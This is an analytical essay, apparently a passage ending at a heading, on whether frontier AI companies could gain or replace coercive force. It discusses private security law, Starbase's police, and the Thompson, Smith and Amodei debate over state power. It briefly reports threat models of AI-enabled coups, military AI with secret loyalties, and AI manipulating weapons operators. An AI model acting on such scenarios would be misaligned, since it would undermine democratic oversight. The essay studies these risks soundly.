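# Frontier AI companies and coercive force: what they lack, what might replace it, and how they could gain it

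## What coercive force is, and why its absence might matter

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They control large data centres and employ many of the people who know how to build such models, and the biggest reach hundreds of millions of users. Some researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, worry that such a firm could one day seize political power or escape a government's control. Yet none of these firms has an army, a police force or a prison. A chief executive can dismiss an engineer or close a customer's account, but has no force that could arrest a senator or fight a battalion.

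People disagree about how much that protects everyone else. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first as the gravest risk, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. The companies have the computing power, models, expertise and users. The main thing they lack, he writes, is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal for them to build, or at least exceedingly suspicious. Even so, he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers. He also suggests that companies publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, which implies that they might be able to get it.

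Governments clearly have the advantage for now. In early 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier from defence work, after the company refused to drop two limits on the military use of its models. The economics writer Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that rigorous enforcement could cut the firm off from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and so "kill the company outright". He saw the designation as more of a threat than an all-out attack, and the two sides soon resumed talks. Anthropic had no comparable way to threaten the Department of War.

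### Force and the state

Coercive force is the organised ability to arrest, detain, injure or kill people, or to take and hold places, against resistance. The condition of resistance matters most, because many organisations can move people who are willing to move.

In modern countries this ability belongs to the state, and the German sociologist Max Weber based a famous definition of the state on it. *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines the state by its means, because states have pursued too many different aims for those to distinguish them from every other association. For Weber, a state is a group of people that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a particular territory.

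The state's monopoly is on the right to use violence. Kin groups once used force routinely and criminals still do, but using force does not make a gang a government. Other bodies may rightfully use force only as far as the state permits. Nightclub doormen and armed company guards, for example, work under licences that the state can revoke. Weber also said that force is neither the normal nor the only means of the state, and most people pay their taxes without ever meeting anyone who could make them.

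### Taking, compelling and deterring

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways an armed body can get what it wants. It can take it, which he called brute force, or it can use coercion, hurting people and threatening to hurt them more until they hand it over. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, warns that soldiers tend to hear "brute force" as indiscriminate violence, which is not what Schelling meant.

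Coercion has two forms. Deterrence is threatening harm to stop someone from acting, and compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, is threatening harm to make someone act. Parking enforcement uses both, as well as brute force. A sign warning that cars will be towed is deterrence, and a wheel clamp that stays on until the driver pays is compellence. Towing a badly parked car is brute force, because it doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation.

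The clamp example also shows why compellence is usually harder than deterrence. Someone who wants to deter can set up the danger and wait for the other side to make the first move. Someone who wants to compel has to start something painful, or irrevocably commit to it, and be able to bear it until it works. The target must know what to do and by when, and must believe that the pain will stop afterwards. A driver whose car is clamped knows the fee and trusts that the clamp will come off. The threatener must also still have something to gain if the threat is carried out. Schelling illustrates this with a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is, until his mate laughs. A man with a cut throat can't tell them anything, and the prisoner knows it.

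Coercion does not require bloodshed. In June 1945 French troops under de Gaulle occupied a province of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the message worked. Schelling admired the method because it was not quite capable of provoking a violent response. People who think a company's control of computing power could replace soldiers are hoping for something similar. But Truman was dealing with an ally and had a far larger army than de Gaulle, so the case is weaker evidence that a party with no army could do the same.

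Unlike coercive force, influence fails when the other person firmly refuses. A lobbyist may have a large budget and know every legislator, but if a legislator says no, the lobbyist has to try another argument. If a debtor says no to a bailiff with a court order, the bailiff can take the debtor's property anyway, and if the debtor blocks the door, the police come. Influence is not weaker in every respect, since a lobbyist may well change more in a year than a thousand bailiffs do.

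Most of AI's effect on the distribution of power today falls on the lobbyist's side of this line. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI shifts power in society, sorts power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (control over knowledge), narrative (control over the stories people hear), authoritative (control through law and institutions) and physical. AI's most obvious power now is epistemic and narrative. The paper's physical category includes control over critical infrastructure as well as armies and police, which is a contestable choice. A firm that runs a hospital's computers can switch them off, but it can't make a doctor who refuses its demands comply. Whether switching them off is still a kind of force is one of the main disagreements in arguments over AI companies.

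### Resisting a government and ruling in its place

A power grab is taking control of a state, or escaping its control, by illegitimate means. A company is within its rights to resist the government by turning down a defence contract or beating a ministry in court, but if it successfully defies a court order, it has escaped the state's control. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI systems to do what soldiers, officials or experts would otherwise have to do. This is the subject of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses "AI-enabled power grab" to mean people using AI to seize control over existing institutions. It also cautions that seizing one institution, even a government, falls far short of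 making all the important decisions about the future.

Taking over a state requires far more power than escaping its control. To escape, a company only has to make the state leave it alone. North Korea has managed this against the United States, which has the most powerful military in the world. Ben Thompson argued in *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery, March 2026) that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea because North Korea has nuclear weapons. But those weapons don't let North Korea set American tax rates or appoint American judges.

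Schelling's distinction helps to explain how a weak party can hold off a strong one. Opposing strengths can cancel each other out but pain does not, so a side that would lose any battle may still be able to hurt its opponent. Jewish militants in Palestine in the late 1940s could not expel the British, but they could cause enough pain, fear and frustration to influence somebody's decision eventually. Timing matters a great deal to anyone who tries this. A company that wants to keep the police out of its data centre needs only deterrence before they arrive. Once they are inside, it has to make them stop something they are already doing, and Schelling observed that this is much like compellence, with all the added difficulty.

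A ruler needs people to keep filing tax returns, running power stations, hearing court cases and answering the phone at the pensions office. Schelling wrote that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, so it can't make people do this work. Threats can help, since a frightened official can still sign papers, but somebody has to deliver the threats and check the papers. Weber argued that organised rule needs continuous administration, and therefore an obedient staff and material resources such as weapons, money and buildings. He thought staff obey partly because they believe the ruler has a right to command and partly for pay and honour, and that the fear of losing pay and honour is their final and decisive tie to the ruler.

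A company that wanted to govern a country would lack not only soldiers but also officials, the buildings and budgets they work with, and some reason for the public to accept its orders. Forethought notes that even dictators rely on other people in this way today, and its central worry is that advanced AI could end that reliance by doing those people's work. If that happened, a company able to resist a government would be closer to being able to replace it. Until then, whether a company could resist a government and whether it could replace one are separate questions. Someone could be quite sure that no AI company will ever run the United States and still be unsure whether the US government will always be able to make one obey.

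### Three tests for a substitute

A company without soldiers might still own something that does what soldiers do. Three tests are useful for judging any candidate:

1. Can it impose a cost that the target cannot avoid, except by giving in?
2. Can it make a person who refuses comply?
3. Does it keep working once the target answers with force?

A police force passes all of them. It can fine people, arrest them and hold them in a cell, and a suspect can't opt out the way a customer can cancel a subscription. If a person refuses to come to the station, officers can carry him or use what Schelling calls a "come-along" hold, which hurts when he resists and stops hurting when he walks. If he fights, more officers come. If he has a gun, armed officers come, and the army can be called in as a last resort. This ability to meet resistance with more force is what most distinguishes the police from others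 who can make life unpleasant.

A wheel clamp, by contrast, immobilises a car, and most drivers pay to have it removed. But a driver with an angle grinder can cut it off in a few minutes, and the clamping firm's next step is to call the police. Much private power similarly depends on the police when someone resists. Schelling noticed that landlords rarely throw tenants out physically, because cutting off the water and electricity works just as well and is less likely to start a fight. This works well on tenants who would rather move than fight, but if a tenant breaks the lock on the meter cupboard, the landlord also has to call the police.

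A police force passes the tests only against opponents it can outmatch, and only while its officers obey. Passing also depends on who the target is. When German bombs fell on London in 1940, they were pure violence to the people underneath them, but to Churchill and his government they were mostly a cause of inefficiency. They made people late for work or afraid to go, and a few casualties were not going to coerce his decisions. The same may be true when a company shuts down a service on which millions of people rely. Those people could be miserable within the hour, while the handful of officials who can grant the company's demand feel only that they have another problem to manage.

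### Where opinion divides

People who have thought about AI companies and political power fall roughly into three camps, and many borrow from more than one.

Some think the state's force is decisive. Thompson argues that the people with guns will not tolerate a private power that claims independence from the government.

Others think a company's other assets can substitute for force. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, imagines police and armies that depend entirely on one company's AI for protection. *The Closing Window* (2026) is concerned with AI companies' growing political and economic power, which could weaken a government's ability to restrain them.

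Still others hold that companies could use a state's force or build their own. They might use a state's force through military AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve one master but are disposed to serve another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a company at the technological frontier could very rapidly build an automated military from scratch.

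## What force technology companies have today, and what the law allows

The three camps disagree about what AI companies could do, but they all assume that the companies have very little force now. That seems right, although the companies publish so little about their security that outsiders can only estimate how much force they have.

### Guards, police and soldiers

The United States has well over a million private security guards, compared with 700,000 to 800,000 police officers, depending on who is counted, and about 1.3 million active-duty military personnel. The guards don't form a single force, because they work for thousands of different employers, and many of them are unarmed.

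OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not publish how many guards they employ or hire through contractors. The best public clue is what they spend on protecting their executives. Publicly traded American companies must disclose executives' pay and perks, including personal security, in an annual proxy statement to shareholders. Meta reported spending about $23 million on protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family in 2023. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported about $8 million for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2024. These sums exclude guards at offices and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in their early years, so no comparable record exists for that period.

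In 2025 a Texas county agreed to provide eight sheriff's deputies to a small city for $3.5 million over five years, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX company town is creating its own police squad* (Lahiri, 2026). The deal later collapsed, but it gives a rough price of $87,500 per deputy per year. At that price, Meta's $23 million would pay for about 260 deputies. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has well over a thousand police officers, while Menlo Park, the much smaller city where Meta is based, has a few dozen.

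The real number of bodyguards must be far lower than 260, because protecting a billionaire costs more per guard than patrolling a small town. But a rich company could afford more guards than a small city has police officers. This would help the company less than one might expect, because Meta's guards would have to call the Menlo Park police for help, while those officers can call for reinforcements up to the National Guard.

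### What a guard may do

A guard's powers come mostly from the property owner, who may tell a visitor to leave and may generally use reasonable force against a trespasser who refuses. The guard does this on the owner's behalf. Beyond that, a guard usually has the same power of arrest as any other private citizen, which varies between states. In Texas, anyone may arrest a person who commits a felony, or an offence against the public peace, in front of them. The guard then has to hand the suspect over to the police. A guard can't get a search warrant or follow a suspect home and break down the door, and one who uses too much force can face the same assault charge as anybody else.

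States also decide who may work as a security guard. In Texas, the Department of Public Safety, which runs the state police, licenses security companies and their guards, and guards need further training and a separate authorisation to carry a gun at work. If a company's guards began to act like a rival police force, the company would be relying on permits from the government it was defying.

### Private armies

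If a company hired several thousand guards, gave them rifles and trained them to fight as units, the main Supreme Court precedent would be a case about an 1879 parade in Chicago. Herman Presser led about 400 armed men through the streets. They belonged to the Lehr und Wehr Verein, a society of German-American workers that practised military drill. Under Illinois law, only the state militia and federal troops could associate as a military company or parade with arms without a licence from the governor. Presser had none, and a court fined him $10.

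In *Presser v. Illinois* (1886) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, partly because it held that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, restrained only the federal government. The Court abandoned that position in 2010. But in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which recognised an individual right to keep a gun for self-defence, it had read *Presser* as holding that states may ban private paramilitary organisations.

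Many states forbid private militias. Texas bars any group other than the state's own forces and federal troops from associating as a military company or parading in public with firearms in a city. In 1982 a federal judge used this law against the Texas Emergency Reserve, a paramilitary arm of the Ku Klux Klan, after Klansmen had harassed Vietnamese fishermen on the Gulf coast.

The Texas law does not set a number at which armed guards become a military company. Armed guards at a data centre's gate are almost certainly legal, and a battalion that practises capturing government buildings is almost certainly not. A company that expanded its guard force slowly and described each step as site security might stay in the unclear area between them for some time. Enforcing the ban also requires someone willing to go to court and officials willing to carry out the judge's order.

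Federal law on weapons is stricter. Since 1986, private owners have been allowed to hold only machine guns that were already lawfully registered, and newer ones are reserved for government agencies and their suppliers. A 2018 law forbids fitting a dangerous weapon to a drone without authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration. Unauthorised possession of an anti-aircraft missile carries at least 25 years in prison. Arms manufacturers can hold some of these weapons for government work, so an AI company that became a weapons maker could lawfully hold more of them.

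Congress has also made an exception for private guards at nuclear power plants, who may use machine guns if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves. Data centres have no such exception, but the nuclear one makes it easier to imagine. If the government came to see stealing a model as about as dangerous as sabotaging a reactor, the companies could ask for heavier weapons on national security grounds and might get them.

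In Britain, private guards need a licence from a public regulator and don't carry guns on ordinary sites. The Public Order Act 1936, passed when Oswald Mosley's fascist Blackshirts were marching, bans organisations trained or equipped to usurp the functions of the police or armed forces. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary provides armed protection at nuclear sites. Operators help pay for it, but its officers are police and answer to a public authority. In the United States, by contrast, nuclear plant operators get permission to arm their own guards.

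### Starbase, the city that SpaceX built

An American company can also get police protection by having its employees form a city. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has done this at its launch site near Boca Chica beach, at the southern tip of Texas. This matters for AI because SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported the purchase in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) described xAI as a SpaceX subsidiary.

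On 3 May 2025 the people living around SpaceX's launch site voted 212 to 6 to make the area a city called Starbase. Most of the 283 eligible voters were apparently SpaceX workers (Gonzalez and Vertuno, 2025, *Musk gets his Texas wish*). SpaceX was already managing roads and utilities there and providing schooling and medical care. The new city had a preliminary budget of about $1.9 million, and The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the city wanted to borrow $1.55 million of this from SpaceX interest-free and repay it out of property taxes.

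Starbase first paid off-duty sheriff's deputies for security, though not around the clock, according to KRGV's *Cameron County sheriff’s deputies to patrol city of Starbase* (2025). In August 2025, an agenda from Cameron County (2025) listed proposed agreements with the city for law enforcement and use of the jail. Under the patrol contract, two of the eight deputies would have been on duty at a time. The contract fell through mainly because it lacked civil service protections, Lahiri reported. The jail agreement set a price of $100 per inmate per day, plus costs such as medical care.

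In February 2026 the city's commission approved a city police department. Kent Myers, the city administrator at the time, said SpaceX had many assets there and "those assets need to be protected". The county had also struggled to serve such a remote place. Law enforcement calls rose from 70 in 2019 to 420 in 2025, according to a city memo cited in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Dusty Texas Town Needs Some Law and Order*. Some incidents involved people who came to see or speak to Musk.

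KXXV's *Belton lieutenant lands Starbase police chief role* reported that Glenn Bennett, a police lieutenant from Belton, Texas, had accepted the job of public safety director and future police chief in Starbase, the city that is home to SpaceX. The city hired him in June 2026 and by early September was looking for two sergeants and six officers, according to Police1's *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department*. They will drive Cybertrucks, electric pickups made by Musk's car company, Tesla. An internal memo promised "comfortable," "futuristic" and "cool" uniforms. The department then still needed equipment, enough staff and approval from the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement before it could start patrols.

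The administrator proposed a part-time municipal court to handle the police department's tickets in the same month as the police vote. In late September the city was still looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor, according to Koithan (2026), *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government*. Starbase has no jail and was using the county's while it set up the department.

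Starbase's planned force of nine officers is about the right size for a small industrial town. It would have about 18 officers for every thousand of the city's roughly 500 residents, compared with a national figure of between two and three, but most of the people it would protect live elsewhere. SpaceX had more than 3,400 employees and contractors at the site by 2024, according to company figures that the county published, so the force would have between two and three officers per thousand workers. It would be far too small to resist the county sheriff, let alone the state.

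### A city force with company voters

The Starbase police will legally belong to the city, a public body under Texas law, and its officers will get their powers from the state. Texas cities often state this in their ordinances. A 2023 ordinance on eCode360, an online collection of municipal codes, gives another city's police the status of peace officers, with all the powers that state law confers, and requires them to swear an oath and hold a state licence. Starbase's officers will need the same licence. SpaceX, like any other company, cannot lawfully order city police to arrest anyone.

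Police officers also have legal duties that private guards mostly do not. The Constitution limits when police may search or arrest people, and someone whose rights a Starbase officer violates can sue under federal civil rights law, which rarely applies to private guards. Owning the streets would not free SpaceX from these limits. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), a shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. The deputy arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for refusing to stop handing out religious literature on the sidewalk. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction because people in a company town have the same freedom of speech and religion as people elsewhere.

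Courts outside Starbase also limit the force. A Texas municipal court can try violations of city ordinances and minor offences punishable only by a fine. Its judge can sign arrest warrants, but anyone accused of an offence that carries jail time goes before a county or district court. In 2025 state legislators considered a bill to make refusing an order to evacuate the beach punishable by up to 180 days in jail. A Starbase officer might make an arrest under such a law, but a county judge or jury would decide the case.

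SpaceX has power over the city because its employees hold two of the commission's three seats. According to the City of Starbase's *City Commission* page, the mayor, Bobby Peden, is SpaceX's vice president of Texas test and launch, Jordan Buss is one of its senior directors, and Lois Wallace works remotely on clinical trials for a pharmaceutical company. The commission appoints the police chief, who reports to it. The city's job description, *Public Safety Director / Future Chief of Police*, listed the protection of "nationally significant aerospace infrastructure" among the priorities and said the ideal candidate would thrive in a "startup-like environment".

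In most cities with one big employer, a mayor who angers the company can still look to voters for support. That would be harder in Starbase, where most voters work for SpaceX or live with someone who does, and SpaceX owns nearly all the private land. The city pays the police chief, but SpaceX pays the mayor, who helps decide whether to keep him. SpaceX could influence the chief without giving him an illegal order, by hiring, promoting and housing the people who elect his bosses.

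This arrangement may be innocent. People who live beside rockets have good reason to want police nearby, and a commission of rocket engineers may well run a small town competently. But it removes the usual local check on a company that wants the police to favour it. Texas conflict-of-interest law helps only to a limited extent. A local official with a substantial interest in a business must normally declare it and abstain from decisions that specially affect that business, but once a majority of the body has declared similar interests, those members may take part.

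This rule could soon matter. SpaceX wants a property tax break from Starbase for a gas-fired power plant and computing centre whose initial stages will cost about $24 billion (Greenwood, November 2026, *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*). The city planned a public hearing for 9 December. The land used to lie within Brownsville, the nearest large city, which removed it from its limits at SpaceX's request (Ardary, 2026, *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed from city*). In exchange, SpaceX agreed to fund $220 million of water and wastewater projects in Brownsville (Garcia, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential SpaceX land deal*). Starbase annexed the site. When SpaceX made its request, Brownsville was considering a temporary ban on new data centres, which it later adopted.

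SpaceX has had less success with governments whose voters are not its employees. Cameron County's commissioners voted 3 to 2 against holding a hearing on the company's request for a full ten-year exemption from county taxes, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX, la contea texana nega l'udienza sugli sgravi di Starbase*. SpaceX had warned that it would make future investments elsewhere without the exemption. The company also wants to buy about 1,200 acres of state-managed land around the launch site, partly to keep trespassers out. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, asked the parks department to take no action on the sale during her transition.

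Starbase has sought to annex another 7,133 acres, including parts of a national wildlife refuge and a state park, and scheduled hearings for September. Annexation does not transfer ownership, but it would enlarge the area that the city governs and its police patrol. The streets of Boca Chica Village, the city's largest residential neighbourhood, are already closed to the public.

### Who would defend a data centre

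SpaceX says it will use the new centre to train AI systems for uses including medical research, advanced manufacturing and national security. Because the site lies inside Starbase, the company will have its own guards on the property and a friendly police force around it. They should be able to deal with burglars and protesters, and perhaps an armed intruder, but a drone would be harder to handle.

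Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one can be a serious crime, even for the owner of a building it is hovering over. Jamming its radio signal is generally illegal as well. For years only a few federal departments had clear authority to bring drones down. In December 2025 the Secret Service jammed an unauthorised drone at the Army-Navy football game, according to Police1. A law passed that month extended the authority, for certain threats, to state and local police who complete federal training and certification, but not to private guards. If Starbase's police qualified, they might lawfully bring down a drone that SpaceX's own guards could not.

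Defending against a missile or other military attack is the job of the armed forces, not of eight or nine police officers. The armed forces decide what to protect and have no general duty to put air defences around a particular company's building. A large data centre is also hard to protect because it can't be moved or hidden. Much of its cooling and electrical equipment stands outdoors, so an attacker could stop the computers without hitting them. A company that builds abroad, as OpenAI and its partners have been doing in Abu Dhabi, depends on the host country's air defences and whatever help that country's allies choose to send.

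If the attacker were the American government, no one could lawfully use force to defend the company. The company could go to court, but its guards would be committing crimes if they fought federal agents who came with a valid warrant. So would the Starbase police, since a city has no authority to block federal officers.

A government probably would not need to storm the building either. The Starbase centre will generate its own electricity, so officials could not shut it down just by disconnecting it from the public grid. But SpaceX uses about two million gallons of water a day in the area, and its payments for Brownsville's projects do not guarantee it any. "We are in line like everyone else," a SpaceX representative told the city's commissioners, The Texas Tribune reported. The power plant will also need gas from outside, and the main road between Brownsville and Starbase is a state highway.

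## The view that the state's force settles the matter

Ben Thompson thinks a government that can cut off a data centre's gas and water will choose to do so if AI becomes as powerful as the people building it expect. His March Stratechery essay is about the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, but his reasoning would apply to any company and any state.

### Thompson's argument

The argument has five steps:

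1. A law binds people only if somebody is able to enforce it.
2. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do.
3. If AI becomes one of these capabilities, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. No state will tolerate a power base that asserts independence from its control.
5. So the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader.

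Thompson calls international law fake because nobody stands above countries to enforce it. Just after the United States attacked Iran, he thought it pointless to argue about which side had broken the law, since the winner would decide. In *Ben Thompson* (2026), an interview on The a16z Show, he said that domestic law also depends on enforcement. He ultimately pays his taxes because otherwise someone with a gun will come and take him to jail.

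This view is too strong if it means that force alone sustains the law. The people who use force for the state usually obey for reasons other than the threat of force against them. Thompson partly accepts this, since he also said that laws depend on people agreeing to follow them, though whoever successfully inflicts violence has the final say. His argument requires only that force decides matters once agreement has broken down.

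Thompson took the comparison with nuclear weapons from Amodei, who had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson asked what would follow if people took this literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. Amodei was talking about exports to a rival country, not his own company's standing with Washington. But he does believe that AI matters this much. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared its effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so".

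An AI company that persuaded the US government to leave it alone would still have to worry about foreign governments, particularly China's. Thompson, who lived in Taiwan for nearly two decades, worries about TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips. He argues that if AI is as important as nuclear weapons and American export controls keep it from China, China's best move may be to destroy TSMC so that nobody has AI. He praised Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, for being honest about what such beliefs imply. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban.

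Thompson also named two differences between AI and the bomb. Governments can track and intercept nuclear material much more easily than software. The US government also built the bomb itself, while private companies build AI because only sales to everyone can pay for it. Thompson compared this to the early days of Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce sold chips to the government but refused to design them for it, because he expected the much larger commercial market to pay for faster improvement. Thompson put government AI contracts at single-digit billions of dollars, against industry spending approaching a trillion dollars a year. A government that destroyed a leading AI company would therefore lose something it couldn't easily rebuild, so it has good reason to prefer subordinating the company.

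### Private nuclear weapons

Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei, reached the same conclusion in Noahpinion. He argued that a state needs a monopoly on force to function, because it could no longer make laws or protect the public if a private militia could defeat it. This is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Although one bomb could not defeat the US military, the military could not stop its owner from destroying a city. People in the AI industry expect their technology to become at least that powerful, so Smith thinks a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking to own nuclear weapons.

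Smith is wrong about tanks, because federal law lets a private owner register a working tank gun as a "destructive device". He is right that private citizens cannot legally possess nuclear bombs, which the Atomic Energy Act prohibits under criminal penalty. But since 1954 the same act has let private companies own nuclear reactors under a federal licence, so the nuclear precedent allows some private ownership under close supervision.

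Smith also defines a monopoly on force differently from Weber, who meant a monopoly on the right to use violence. For Smith, a state loses its monopoly as soon as anyone else is able to beat it, even if they never try. Smith thinks that if one company built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and kept control of it, its chief executive would become "the Emperor of Earth" whether he wanted the title or not. If several companies did, their leaders would be warlords and governments would be subordinate to them.

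In that scenario, a company with no soldiers defeats every army in the world. Smith therefore thinks a company's lack of soldiers protects the state only temporarily, and he expects states to act before that protection ends. He tells AI companies they can either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting.

### The argument from elections

Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms maker Anduril, has a different reason for thinking that AI companies should defer to the government. In a post that Thompson quotes, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a seemingly simple ban on autonomous weapons except for defence requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defence. For example, it is not obvious whether defending an asset during an attack counts as defence, or whether parking a carrier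 group off a hostile country's coast does. Whoever answers these questions is making military policy, and voters can't remove a chief executive who answers them badly.

Luckey's company sells weapons to the same department, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. His argument is that elected leaders should control the army whether it has muskets or drones, so it doesn't depend on AI being especially powerful. It supports only governments that act with democratic authority. If a president wanted a company's models to help him cancel an election, Luckey's principle would support the company's refusal. If Thompson is right, the president would try to crush the company anyway, as would a dictator.

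Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* argued that the Department of War was enforcing its own demands with little involvement from elected lawmakers, since Congress had passed no law to govern military uses of AI or define fully autonomous weapons. On this view, if AI is as important as both Thompson and Amodei claim, the scandal is that Congress has done nothing. Thompson agrees that Congress should act, at least on surveillance, because the government can legally buy personal data in bulk and AI makes it much easier to analyse. But he thinks that if the law is not the standard, some individual has to decide, and he doesn't want that to be an unelected executive.

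In a post that Smith quotes, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, agreed that the military should probably not sign contracts that limit its policies, and that companies should not try to set such limits. But he pointed out that the elected Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted Anthropic's terms before the Trump administration changed its mind. Ball thought the department should have cancelled the contract and explained in public why it found the limits unacceptable. By threatening to ruin the company instead, he argued, it told everyone who does business with the government that it would take private property whenever it claimed a national security need.

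Smith replied that the dispute was about the state's monopoly on force, not private property. This only partly answers Ball, who did not deny that the government could badly hurt Anthropic but objected to the harm that doing so would cause the country. A state that often uses force against its most useful companies may end up with fewer of them, because investors may put less money into companies that the government can ruin at will, and the best companies may refuse to work with it.

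### Describing and endorsing

Critics accused Thompson of defending the idea that might makes right, and one called his essay an endorsement of fascism. He told his interviewers that it was "not a normative article" and that he wished he had said so in the text. When he wrote that an independent power base was intolerable, he meant that it was intolerable to those with power. The Birchtree critic still thought he was arguing for submission, because he had offered Anthropic a choice between submission and destruction and had told it to align itself with reality.

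Thompson's essay both states preferences and makes a claim about how states behave. He wrote that he would rather the US government held this power than Amodei, and that he didn't trust Amodei's judgement on national security. The claim doesn't depend on those preferences, and someone who hates the idea that might makes right could still expect governments to act on it.

Thompson's prediction is less convincing when he reduces the outcomes to submission and destruction. Early in the essay he mentions a milder one, in which the Department of War stops using Anthropic's models and buys another company's. Anthropic would then have neither submitted nor been destroyed. This can happen as long as several companies sell similar models. The choice is as stark as he says only if one company has something that the government can't buy elsewhere and is afraid to leave in private hands.

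The Birchtree critic also objected that the argument rests on an unproven forecast that AI will matter more than nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to treat Anthropic as a nuclear power today. The objection is weaker against Thompson's reasoning, because he said only what would follow if the forecast were true, and the forecast is largely Anthropic's own.

### Amodei's two dangers

The state's superior force does not fully reassure Amodei. In his January essay, he ranked AI companies below several kinds of government as a threat, but he also wrote that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, was unlikely to be enough to govern AI companies. He suggested that the companies publicly promise not to let any one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. In February, Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei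 expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei was uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power had become concentrated in the industry.

His June essay deals with the balance between state and society. He wrote that states have a legitimate need to protect people, but that a state with too much power becomes a tyranny, and that democracies have spent centuries building legal limits to prevent this. In the United States these include the Bill of Rights and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for law enforcement. He fears that AI could provide a way around them. For example, a fully automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that soldiers might refuse.

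Amodei would therefore ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, and would consider giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for those used abroad. He would also guarantee that anyone facing government action has access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Thompson wants Anthropic to leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, whereas Amodei wants neither the government nor the companies to have full control of AI.

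He also points out that companies such as the East India Company have captured the state or taken on some of its functions. To restrain AI companies, he proposes mandatory testing of powerful models and a government power to block dangerous releases, similar to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He thinks stricter rules may be necessary if AI becomes more like nuclear material than aircraft. He also wants the companies to divide power internally, and cites the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

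Amodei has an interest in a system that leaves Anthropic in private hands, and Anthropic itself designed the trust. But many people without that interest would also be nervous about giving one president sole control of the most powerful AI.

### Acting in time

Thompson says that current AI models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the US military. His conclusion therefore depends on the government acting after AI looks dangerous enough to justify using force, but before AI can protect the company that owns it. If the government acts too early, it accepts the harms Ball describes on the basis of a forecast that may be wrong, and if it acts too late, it may fail.

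North Korea, Thompson's own example, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 even though the United States, a much stronger state, badly wanted to stop it. An AI company would be much easier to stop, because it has no army and the police can reach its staff and offices. But a nuclear programme is easier to recognise. A reactor or a test explosion is hard to explain away, while an AI model that could help overthrow a government might also be the one a bank uses to write its software.

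Amodei made a similar point in January, when he wrote that he was unsure nuclear weapons would deter a country that tried to conquer others with AI. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also thought that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment at which a nuclear response seemed appropriate. Police and armies have the same difficulty with a company. They know how to respond to an armed gang in parliament, but not to officials' gradually increasing reliance on a software firm.

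The evidence on whether governments would notice is mixed. Amodei complained in June that Congress can take years to act and that policy was at least a year behind the technology. But he said policymakers had become more willing to act after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the most advanced models could threaten cybersecurity. He welcomed an executive order from President Trump as a step towards a larger government role.

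Thompson was sceptical of Anthropic's claim to have a model too dangerous to release. But he wrote in Stratechery's *Daily Update* that if the company was right, this raised "even deeper concerns". By publicising the dangers of its own products, Anthropic has made it easier for the government to see them as a threat. A company planning a power grab would probably say much less about those dangers.

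### Nationalisation and a divided state

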